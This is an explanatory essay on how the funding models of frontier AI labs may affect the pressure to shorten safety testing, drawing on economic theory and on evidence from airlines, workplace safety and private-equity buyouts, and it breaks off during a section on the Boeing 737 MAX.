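# Funding models and the pressure to cut safety corners in frontier AI

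## What are the funding models, and what counts as cutting a safety corner?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies do this work, mostly in the United States and China. They must pay for specialised chips, electricity and expensive researchers long before a model earns anything, and they raise the money in different ways. They also mostly decide for themselves how long to test a model before release and what protections to add. Testing takes time, and protections can make a product slower or less useful. A company that is short of cash, or that answers to people who want a return, may therefore have a reason to cut back on both.

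### Three ways to pay for a lab

An independent lab is a company whose main business is AI models and which pays for them with investors' money and its own sales. The best-known examples are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The share of costs covered by sales varies widely and can be very small. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, lost 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million in the first half of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). Its computing fees alone were 1.15 billion yuan, about six times its revenue. A lab in that position can keep operating only while investors are willing to fund it.

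A Big Tech division is an AI unit inside a large listed company that funds it from the profits of other products. Google DeepMind can draw on Google's advertising business, and Meta's AI teams on advertising in Meta's social networks. Microsoft fits the category less neatly because it builds its own models but also held about 27% of OpenAI when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. It also kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, as Fortune (2025) reported. So some of the investors who could press an independent lab for returns are themselves Big Tech companies.

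A founder-funded lab depends mainly on one wealthy founder's money or ability to attract investors. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, was the purest case for years. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, reported that until June 2026 all its money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund also started by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Labs like Elon Musk's xAI also count because, although outsiders invested too, the founder remained the reason to invest and the person in charge.

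| Company | Early 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Independent lab; a for-profit arm under a nonprofit | Independent lab; unlisted public benefit corporation |
| Anthropic | Independent lab, unlisted | Independent lab, listed since November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Big Tech division (still two separate units) | Big Tech division |
| Meta | Big Tech division | Big Tech division |
| Microsoft | Big Tech division and investor in OpenAI | Big Tech division and investor in OpenAI |
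| xAI | Not yet launched; founder-funded from mid-2023 | Unit of the listed company SpaceX, under its founder's control |
| Mistral (France) | Not yet founded; independent lab from spring 2023 | Independent lab |
| DeepSeek | Not yet founded; founder-funded from mid-2023 | Founder-funded, with outside investors since June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Big Tech division | Big Tech division |
| Z.ai | Independent lab, unlisted | Independent lab, listed since January 2026 |

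Only xAI has clearly changed categories. It merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in early 2026 and was renamed SpaceXAI that July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). Formally, this makes it a Big Tech division. But Musk holds 84% of the votes at SpaceX, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026, *AI*), so the unit is still much like a founder-funded lab.

DeepSeek has moved part of the way towards the independent labs' funding model. It raised around 50 billion yuan in its first outside round, including about 20 billion from Liang personally, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Liang already controlled the company and the arrangement preserved his control, so founder-funded still seems the better label.

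Other firms stayed in their category, but their investors changed. Z.ai had venture capital by early 2022, according to *China's AGI Pioneer and Leader Z.ai Listed on Hong Kong Stock Exchange* (2026), a release from its investor Qiming Venture Partners, and it now has public shareholders. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), so almost everything known about its conduct comes from its years as a private company. A claim about xAI in 2024 also can't be assumed to apply to xAI at the end of 2026.

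### Safety frameworks, system cards and legal forms

Outsiders can check a lab's care mostly through documents that the lab publishes. A safety framework is a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the lab tests for (such as helping to build biological weapons) and what it will do if it finds them. Some frameworks have contained a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not ready. A system card, or model card, is the report on tests and risks that a lab publishes with a particular model. It is the main public evidence of whether the lab followed its framework.

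These promises may not be very binding. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, has a panel of seven academics and advocates grade the leading companies. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Two of these companies are independent labs and two are Big Tech companies, so this finding alone does not count against either funding model.

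A company's legal form affects what its directors may do when safety and profit conflict. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the law that governs both, requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Enforcement is limited because directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of that benefit, and only shareholders can sue over the balance. To sue, they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

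In July 2026 a Delaware court gave its first written ruling on directors' duties when control of a public benefit corporation changes hands. MPower Financing, a student lender, was running out of cash and accepted a rescue loan that its lenders could convert into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in its last funding round. Conversion would have raised the lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had not searched hard enough for a better deal. In an ordinary corporation, the directors would have had to run a process reasonably designed to get the best price. The judge dismissed the case because this rule cannot apply to directors who must by law also balance other interests, as the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains. The judge left open whether a looser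 form of heightened review might apply in future.

The ruling matters most to an AI lab if someone tries to buy it. Delaware judges largely leave ordinary business decisions, such as when to launch a product, to directors. The directors of a conventional company could therefore usually delay releasing a model, though they would have to justify the delay as eventually good for shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation can give safety as a reason in its own right, but the statute doesn't require them to choose it.

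OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares but appoints the whole board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, concluded from the company's filings in its *November Update* that directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders on safety decisions and that the foundation can halt a release. The foundation may not use that power, though. Nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect, and its own stake, worth about $130 billion at the time, gains or loses value with the company.

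An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of its shares to the public, according to *Initial Public Offering (IPO)*, a glossary entry from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Before a US IPO, the company files an S-1, a document that describes its finances, governance and risks.

### What counts as a safety corner

Cutting a safety corner means doing less to find or limit a model's risks than the lab had promised or its own safety staff advised, in order to save time or money. It can take several forms:

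- Managers give testers less time than they asked for, or drop planned tests.
- The lab releases a model and publishes its system card weeks later, or never.
- Safety staff advise against a release and executives go ahead anyway.
- The lab withholds computing power, staff or money that it had set aside for safety work.
- A model goes out with weaker safeguards, such as looser filters or less monitoring, than the lab had planned.
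- The lab rewrites a promise so that a step it was bound to take becomes optional or conditional.

Each form of corner-cutting needs a baseline, which weakens the definition because a lab that promises little has few promises to break. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had no published safety framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and its reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If a lab has no such team, its executives have no safety staff to overrule. Counting only broken promises would make the most forthcoming labs look the worst, so missing promises have to be recorded too.

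To count as cutting a corner, a change must also be meant to save time or money. A lab that drops a test because it measured nothing useful, or rewrites a framework because the old one was unworkable, is not cutting a corner, even if the decision is bad. Outsiders often cannot tell why a lab made a change, and in those cases it is safer to report what the lab did and leave the motive open.

### Pressure, room to refuse and conduct

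Arguments about money and safety often run together the pressure on a lab, its ability to resist that pressure, and what it actually did.

Release pressure is the loss, in money or standing, that a lab expects if it delays a model. It might lose customers to a rival, or have to raise its next funding round at a lower price. Room to refuse is the cash, voting control and legal freedom that let a lab's leaders accept that loss. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appealed to this idea in September 2026 when he ruled out an IPO that year. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported him as saying that the company needs to be able to make decisions that do not obviously serve its business or shareholders. Conduct is what the lab then does, such as how long it tests, what it publishes and whether it waits.

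None of these can substitute for another. A lab may hold a model back at great cost despite heavy pressure, or be careless under hardly any. Musk has 84% of the votes, so other shareholders cannot outvote him if he decides to wait. That gives him more room to refuse than almost any other head of a frontier lab has, but it does not mean he will want to. Likewise, the OpenAI Foundation's power to stop a release is evidence about conduct only once the foundation has used it, or has failed to use it when it had good reason to.

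A funding model can affect both the pressure to cut corners and the room to refuse. A rich parent company gives a division more room to refuse, because the division can miss a quarter's sales and still pay its staff. But the parent may also add to the pressure if it wants the new model in its search engine by spring. Whether the division ends up more careful than an independent lab depends on the size of both effects.

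### Tracing an episode to funding

Evidence that a lab cut a safety corner isn't enough to show that its funding was the cause. Suppose a lab allows one week for tests that its staff said would take four, and closes a funding round the next month. The round may have caused the hurry, but a rival may also have been about to release a better model, or the executives may have thought the danger was slight. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI, and leaders with that outlook might test lightly no matter who funded them.

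A financial deadline can explain shortened tests only if the people who shortened them knew about it at the time. The case is much stronger if the release date moved when the deadline moved. A funding round close to a release is weak evidence on its own, because a lab that raises money every few months will have a round near almost any release.

Statements in testimony or documents that money was the reason are stronger evidence, especially messages written while managers were making the decision. Later recollections need more care, because former employees may have a grievance and executives may find it more respectable to blame competitors than investors. Someone who writes that the lab must launch before a rival could be worried about revenue, reputation or who builds the most powerful systems first.

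Even a frank email about money would show only that money influenced one decision. Attributing the decision to the funding model also requires some reason to think that a lab with different backers would have decided otherwise. The best evidence would be a comparison of two labs that differ only in funding, with the same rivals, models of similar ability, and the same laws. No such pair exists among the ten companies in the table. The closest substitute is to compare one lab before and after its funding changed, as with xAI in 2026, but xAI's competitors and the abilities of its models were changing in the same months.

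Chinese labs allow a rough comparison of funding models. On 3 June 2026, Z.ai was a listed independent lab, Alibaba's AI unit was a Big Tech division, and DeepSeek was still funded by its founder, days away from closing its first outside round. None had published a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation. Whether a lab publishes a framework seems to depend more on its country than on its funding. The comparison cannot show whether funding affects matters that outsiders do not see, such as how long each lab tests a model before release.

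## How can the source of money change a decision to release a model?

Suppose a lab has finished training a model, and its managers must decide whether to release it now or test it for another week. If they care only about the lab's finances, they should keep testing as long as

(fall in the chance of an incident) × (loss the lab itself would bear) > (cost of a week's delay).

The fall in the chance of an incident is how much less likely serious harm becomes when testers have another week to find faults and engineers have time to fix them. If the chance drops from 2% to 1.5%, the fall is half a percentage point. The loss the lab would bear includes compensation, fines, lost customers and the lost value of the owners' shares, but not harm that nobody makes the lab pay for. The cost of a week's delay is the release pressure for that week.

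Funding has little direct effect on how much a delay reduces the chance of an incident, which depends mostly on the model and the testers' skill. It has more effect on the possible loss and the cost of the delay, because a lab can lose only as much as it has, and its funders influence how expensive waiting is.

### A worked example

Suppose two firms have equally dangerous models and equally good testers, and differ only in how much they could lose. A serious incident would cost the richer firm $20 billion, while the poorer firm has only $5 billion to lose, however much harm its model does. For either firm, delaying release by a week costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a serious incident by half a percentage point. The delay saves the richer firm an expected $100 million (0.005 × $20 billion), so it keeps testing. The poorer firm would save an expected $25 million, half of what the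 delay costs, so it releases its model.

Now suppose the richer firm's managers expect a late model to lower its share price, raising the cost of a week's delay to $150 million. The richer firm then releases too. After counting the safety benefit, waiting would cost it $50 million, compared with $25 million for the poorer firm. But if the poorer firm has just raised money and has few customers waiting, a week's delay might cost it only $20 million, and it would keep testing while the richer firm launches.

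| Firm | Cost of a week's delay | Loss it would bear | Expected loss avoided | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer | $50 million | $20 billion | $100 million | Tests |
| Poorer | $50 million | $5 billion | $25 million | Releases |
| Richer, fearing for its share price | $150 million | $20 billion | $100 million | Releases |
| Poorer, with little to lose by waiting | $20 million | $5 billion | $25 million | Tests |

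The fall in the share price could be tiny. For a company worth $2 trillion, the extra $100 million is 0.005% of its market value.

Testing usually brings diminishing returns, so the source of money affects how many weeks a lab tests. If each week reduces the risk by four-fifths as much as the week before, the richer firm in the top row stops after four weeks, because a fifth week would save it only about $41 million. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI releases, has a similar result. The lab's best waiting period gets shorter in steps as the cost of delay rises, and longer when the new model is a bigger advance in ability.

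Managers' beliefs about the danger may matter more than how their firm is funded. If the richer firm's managers think a week of testing lowers the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, they expect the testing to save only $10 million, so they release the model at once. A tenfold disagreement about the risk outweighs the fourfold difference in what the two firms could lose.

### Labs too poor to pay for the harm

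Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if it can't pay the full amount a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the legal economist Shavell (1986) explains how this can weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Someone with assets of $30,000 who faces a claim for $100,000 loses $30,000, the same as if the claim had been for $30,000. Shavell's corporate example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the plant even when the benefits don't justify the risk to society, and may then spend too little on safety.

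In Shavell's model, a firm chooses a level of care that costs it x. More care lowers the chance p(x) of an accident that does harm H. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)H, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a risk-neutral firm with assets y smaller than H minimises x + p(x)y. If its assets are low enough, it takes no care, and above that point its care rises with its assets.

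This result assumes strict liability, under which a firm must pay for any accident it causes. The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it was careless. Even a firm that could not pay for all the harm may then find care worthwhile, because with proper care it owes nothing. Shavell assumes, however, that the legal standard of care is the best level for society, and courts might struggle to identify that level for a new kind of AI model.

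Insurance doesn't easily solve the problem either. A poor firm has little reason to buy cover, because much of the premium would pay for losses it would otherwise escape. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies this reasoning to frontier AI, concludes that governments would have to make such firms buy insurance. In Shavell's model, compulsory full insurance produces the right level of care only if insurers can see how careful the firm is. If they can't, the firm takes no care, because doing so wouldn't lower its premium.

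The theory applies most clearly to independent labs with few assets. A Big Tech division has a rich parent company, but the parent's wealth matters only if people who sue the lab can collect from it, and the parent can make that harder by putting the lab in a separate subsidiary. People who sue a lab also normally can't collect from its founder's private fortune.

But some independent labs are rich. The value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake implied that OpenAI was worth around $500 billion in October 2025, all of which its owners could lose. Even most Big Tech companies would be judgment-proof, or unable to pay the full damages, if the harm ran to trillions of dollars. In Shavell's argument, the difference between funding models is therefore largest for mid-sized accidents, which a rich company could pay for but a poor one could not.

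### Harm to outsiders

A lab rich enough to pay any claim will still test too little if the people it harms never sue, or can't prove what caused the harm. Suppose the incident in the worked example does $200 billion of harm in total. Another week of testing is then worth $1 billion to society, 20 times what the delay costs. The richer firm counts a tenth of that benefit and the poorer firm a fortieth. Patient investors and a large cash reserve would not make either firm count the rest, because neither makes the lab pay for strangers' losses.

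Economists call such losses externalities, and pollution is the usual example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, explains that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm.

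When an unsafe model harms a lab's customers, the lab can lose revenue too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI model to other businesses, which bear costs if the model is unsafe. Those businesses will pay more for a safer model, so the provider can profit from making it safer. Competition among the businesses generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, though, and a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the lab.

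Laws that make labs pay for more of the harm can narrow the gap. Leaders can also narrow it by giving weight to strangers' losses for reasons other than money, as the directors of a public benefit corporation may do.

### Gambling with borrowed money

Debt can also protect a lab's owners from the cost of failure. The economists Jensen and Meckling (1976) imagined an entrepreneur who puts $10,000 into a firm and borrows $100 million. The entrepreneur keeps most of the gains if a risky project succeeds, while the lenders bear most of the losses if it fails.

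Suppose a fictional lab owes $10 billion. A cautious plan will make the lab worth $12 billion for certain, leaving the owners $2 billion after they repay the debt. A hasty plan will make it worth either $24 billion or nothing, with equal chances. The lab's average value is still $12 billion, but the owners would get $7 billion on average, because they keep $14 billion if the plan works and the lenders absorb the loss if it doesn't. The owners would prefer the hasty plan even if it had only a 20% chance of success and left the lab worth $4.8 billion on average.

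Jensen and Meckling point out that lenders who expect the owner to take the riskier course will pay less for the firm's bonds. The owner then bears the cost in advance and has a reason to accept limits on what the firm may do. People whom a model might harm cannot charge the lab beforehand for that risk.

This incentive comes from debt, so it is much weaker in a lab funded by selling shares. Shareholders gain if a gamble succeeds, but they also lose if it fails. The theory applies mainly to independent and founder-funded labs that have borrowed heavily relative to their value. A Big Tech parent can usually repay a division's debts from its other profits, so its shareholders would bear the loss from a failed gamble.

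### Pleasing the stock market

A company with plenty of cash and no debt may still rush a model out if its managers worry about the current share price. In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) showed that managers may inflate this year's earnings at the expense of later ones even when investors know they are doing it. Many economists had argued that managers would gain nothing by trying, because investors could work out what was happening.

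In Stein's model, managers can raise this year's earnings by skipping useful spending that outsiders can't see, which costs the firm more next year. Investors use current earnings to predict future ones. They know managers pad the figures, so they subtract the usual amount. If one manager stops padding, investors still subtract it, and the firm looks worse than it is. So managers keep padding, even though it deceives nobody and their firms lose good investments.

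The size of the effect depends on three quantities. Let r be the return that shareholders require, π the weight that managers give to the current share price (from 0 to 1), and α the weight that investors give to this year's earnings when they predict later ones (also from 0 to 1). Managers keep padding until the last dollar they gain this year costs the firm

(1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + πα / r)

dollars next year. If π is zero, this is 1 + r, and managers do no padding. With made-up values of 10% for r, 10% for π and 20% for α, it comes to about $1.47. The managers would then turn down unseen investments that return less than 47%, although their shareholders would gain from anything above 10%.

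Safety testing fits this model fairly well. Outsiders can see when an AI model launches and how well it sells, but they usually know much less about how thoroughly the lab tested it.

Unlisted companies can face this pressure too. In Stein's account, the pressure (π) rises with the chance of a takeover and the need to sell new shares, and falls if the firm has enough cash to fund its own plans. An unlisted lab that is about to raise money may therefore face more pressure than a listed company that never needs to. A founder with most of the votes can block a takeover but may still need to sell shares.

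Stein expected start-ups to feel less of this pressure, because their value often depends on products they haven't developed yet, so current earnings reveal little about it. An AI lab may still feel the pressure if its investors watch its user numbers or the ranking of its latest model instead.

Under this theory, a Big Tech division doesn't have to raise money because its parent has cash. But investors in a mature business pay close attention to current earnings, and the parent may take money from a research unit to keep those earnings up. Stein concluded that a research company can sometimes be better off on its own, even if it needs cash and the parent has plenty.

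Jensen argued in 1986 that market pressure is useful because it stops managers from wasting money on projects that benefit only themselves. He also cited evidence that share prices tend to rise when companies announce more investment, which seems to show that investors reward patience. Stein replied that managers who demand too high a return will approve only excellent projects, so investors would welcome the ones they announce. By the same logic, a company's shares could rise after it announces more spending on safety even if it is still spending too little.

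### Reputation when cash is short

Firms usually have their own reason to be careful, because they want to keep a good reputation. Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, showed that debt can weaken that reason. Bernini, Guillou and Bellone (2013), in *Corporate Financial Structure and Export Quality*, explain why. A firm spends money on quality now so that it can charge higher prices later. If it may go bankrupt first, those later prices are worth less to it, so it spends less on quality. A firm in immediate danger of bankruptcy may even cut quality to make its debt payments. Maksimovic and Titman called this "an involuntary loan from consumers", which the firm repays in lost sales when its reputation suffers.

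Evidence from other industries gives some support to the idea that funding can affect a decision to release a model. *Running on Empty?* (Matsa, 2011) found that heavy debt led US supermarkets to run out of goods more often. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2011) found that airlines' quality fell when they were in financial distress.

The theory suggests that the AI lab most likely to release a risky model is an independent one that is running out of money and has debts to pay. A parent company or founder who reliably covers the losses would remove much of the danger. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that risky releases can damage users' trust, which may make safety more worthwhile than short-term competition suggests. But a lab that expects to run out of money next month has little reason to protect trust that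 would benefit it in three years. Reputation is also a weak protection against rare disasters under any funding model, since customers can't reward a lab for preventing something they never knew might happen.

Outside finance can sometimes support quality. Maksimovic and Titman found that debt can make a firm's promise of quality more credible if its assets would fetch a good price in liquidation. This might apply to a lab that owns valuable data centres, but probably not to one that rents its computing power. *Product Market Efficiency* models a firm that relies on short-term outside finance. If the firm secretly cuts quality, its outside investors capture most of the gain, so it has less reason to do so.

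### What the evidence would have to show

If a shortage of money is the main cause of corner-cutting, we should expect independent labs to test less than Big Tech divisions with models of similar ability. We should also expect them to cut testing most when their cash is low or a large debt is due, and to test for longer once they have raised enough money. A founder-funded lab would likely be about as careful as a Big Tech division while its founder can easily pay, and less careful otherwise.

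If the share price matters more than the need for cash, Big Tech companies should rush releases most when their shares have fallen or investors are waiting for results, despite their large cash reserves. An independent lab should rush more after an IPO, even though the sale has raised cash, because its managers now face a share price every day. Rushing just before a private funding round would not show which matters more, since both explanations predict it.

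A lab's position in the race could matter more than its source of money. A rival's launch can give a lab more to lose by delaying, whoever funds it, and in formal models of racing teams, competition alone can lead teams to take less care. If race position does matter more, release dates and testing times should follow rivals' launches under all three funding models, and change little when a lab raises money or lists its shares.

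## What do other industries show about money and safety?

Researchers have tested these theories in industries where accidents are common enough to count. Most of the evidence suggests that companies become less safe when they are short of cash or trying to hit an earnings target. The effects are usually moderate, around 5% to 15% more accidents, injuries or deaths. Studies of stock market ownership have produced conflicting results.

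### Airlines with thin profits

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined the finances and accident records of 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. The main financial measure was operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs but before interest and tax. Rose compared each year's margin with the following year's accidents, because a crash can itself destroy profits. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

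When Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, the estimated effect of profitability on safety became larger. The effect therefore can't be explained by lasting differences in management, such as some managers being good at both making money and avoiding crashes. But an airline whose management got worse could still have lost money and become less safe as a result.

The effect seemed to come mainly from the smaller airlines. Among the largest, profit had no clear effect on accidents, perhaps because they could raise money more easily or because the regulator watched them more closely. The accident data were too limited to prove that size mattered. The difference was clearer in reports of incidents, meaning hazardous events that caused no serious harm. Each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reports at small airlines, but with more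 reports at the largest. Careful airlines may also report more of their incidents, which makes these figures harder to trust.

Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997), in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, also found more accidents at less profitable airlines. According to *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016), the 1997 study also found some evidence that debt mattered, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. That fits the theory of limited liability, since the owners of such an airline have little left to lose.

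Madsen later studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found a different pattern, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, and least safe when results were close to their profit goal. For every 10% by which an airline's results differed from that goal, the chance of an accident fell by 7%. Both studies could be right, because Rose measured how profitable an airline was, while Madsen measured how far its results were from a target.

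### Debt, cash and injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw matched injury records from 25,380 US workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 firms that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a firm's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, injuries the next year were about 5.6% higher, and injuries serious enough to make someone miss a day of work were 6.5% higher. Current injuries were unrelated to future debt, so the injuries are unlikely to have caused the debt.

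The evidence on cash was weaker. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but this pattern disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They therefore looked for events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety, and compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones.

| Event | Who gained or lost cash | Estimated change in injuries | Main weakness |
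|---|---|---|---|
| A 2004 US tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad | Firms with foreign profits gained | 8.7% fewer | Less clear when the authors matched workplaces within industries |
| The credit crisis of 2007–08 | Firms with large debts falling due lost | 11.9% more | The two groups' injury rates were already moving differently |
| Swings in the oil price, 2002–09 | Oil producers gained when prices rose, including for their other businesses | 8.4% fewer | Only 150 affected workplaces, in 19 firms |

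These percentages are for a change in yearly cash flow worth 14.6% of a firm's assets, much more than the tax holiday or the crisis involved. After the tax holiday, injuries at the affected workplaces fell by only about 2.4% relative to the others. Still, three unrelated events would be unlikely to point the same way if cash made no difference. However, a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small and that a firm can save money in ways that hurt workers without breaking a rule.

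Debt seems to affect customers as well as workers. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that firms with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product and had more severe recalls. Firms with more debt coming due when the financial crisis began also had more recalls. Recalls are an imperfect measure of danger because they miss defects that firms hide.

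Lenders can add to the pressure directly. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain power over how it is run, and they often use that power to cut costs. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety gets worse after such interventions. Earlier research had mostly described the benefits of lenders' supervision.

More money doesn't always make a workplace safer, though. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied US metal mines, whose income rises and falls with world prices. When prices rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially. A higher price gives a mine more cash, but the mine also loses more revenue for every hour it spends on safety instead of digging. In an ordinary boom, the incentive to keep digging outweighed the benefit of the extra cash. Injuries fell only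 when a mine gained cash without that added incentive.

### Earnings targets

A listed company's shares can fall sharply if its profit is a cent below what analysts forecast. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied what happens to workers when managers try to avoid this. They used more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 US firms between 2002 and 2011. They picked out firms that met the forecast exactly or beat it by no more than two cents a share, since earlier research had found these firms were more likely to have managed their earnings to do so.

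UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports a median injury rate of 4.24 per 100 employees at these firms and 3.69 at the rest. After the two researchers accounted for other differences, the gap was between 5% and 15%. They put it at roughly 12% in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

Injuries at these firms rose when managers cut optional spending and when each employee produced more. This suggests that the firms trained and supervised people less and worked them harder. Caskey and Ozel had to infer the cuts to training and supervision, because companies don't publish what they spend on safety. They also couldn't observe the pressure directly. A firm may land just above the forecast by luck, which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

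The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raised a firm's insurance costs more, and at firms with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. So managers seem less willing to trade safety for earnings when injuries quickly lose the firm money or business.

Workers can at least demand higher pay for dangerous jobs, but a factory's neighbours can't bargain with it that way. Thomas and colleagues found in 2022 that US firms released 15% more toxic pollution when they met or narrowly beat their forecasts than when they missed them or beat them by a lot (also reported in UCLA Anderson Review). Pressure to meet a target can therefore harm people outside the company too.

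### Changes of owner

If the stock market causes some of these injuries, companies should become safer when they leave it. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) followed 244 listed US companies that private equity funds bought between 1997 and 2007. These funds buy whole companies, usually with heavy borrowing, and aim to sell them a few years later. In the four years after a buyout, injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% of their pre-buyout level, relative to similar-sized workplaces in the same industry.

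The fall was larger at companies that many analysts had followed, or whose big shareholders had traded in and out quickly. It was also larger at companies that had been public before the buyout than at those that had been private. Both patterns fit the idea that market pressure had been doing harm, although the three economists call that conclusion speculative. Executives told the economists that the new owners also brought closer monitoring and a return to the company's main business. The fall was smaller where the buyout used more debt, which matches the earlier results on borrowing.

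Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, found the opposite in nursing homes. They used records of 4.2 million patients who had short stays in US homes between 2000 and 2017. In that time private equity funds bought 1,674 of about 12,400 for-profit homes. In a simple comparison, deaths during a stay or in the 90 days after it rose by only about 2% following a buyout. But the homes had also begun admitting healthier patients, so this comparison understated the harm.

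To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that patients tend to choose a home near where they live. Whether a private equity fund owns the nearest home has little to do with how ill a patient is. They estimated the rise in deaths at 11%, though a few groups of patients did slightly better. Nursing assistants spent 3% fewer hours on each patient, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled. The method can't fully rule out that the funds picked homes that were going to change anyway.

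A fall in safety is more likely to be noticed, and to cost the owner money, in a factory than in a nursing home. A factory that injures its workers faces inspections, lost production and perhaps a lower price when the fund sells it. Governments pay about 75% of the average nursing home's revenue, and patients are often too frail to judge the care or move elsewhere. The same kind of owner, seeking a quick profit, may therefore improve safety in factories but damage it in nursing homes.

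Studies comparing the safety of listed and private companies have produced conflicting results. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that US coal mines became more dangerous under listed owners, mainly where productivity rose most. The increase was concentrated at mines whose previous private owners had strong local ties. Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, found fewer injuries at listed firms than at comparable private ones. They attribute this to closer attention from reporters and regulators. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at the listed firms.

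Analysts may also improve safety. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2022) found that firms followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, and that their managers talked about safety more often on calls with investors. So being listed brings pressure to hit targets, but also more people who might notice a safety problem. The evidence that safety suffers when firms are close to missing earnings targets is more consistent than the evidence on whether listed companies are safer overall.

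### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing was a rich listed company when two of its new 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight software called MCAS relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing made a profit of more than $10 billion in 2018, so a lack of cash can't explain how it designed the plane.

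In September 2020, the majority staff of the US House transportation committee published the fullest official account of Boeing's decisions. They concluded that Boeing cut costs and protected the schedule because it was under great financial pressure to compete with the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient airliner that Airbus had launched in 2010.

The pressure affected the plane's design partly through pilot training. Airlines wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator sessions, and Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if the regulator required them. According to the committee's staff, notes from a 2013 meeting show Boeing employees worrying that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the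 MCAS software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share that finding with the regulator.

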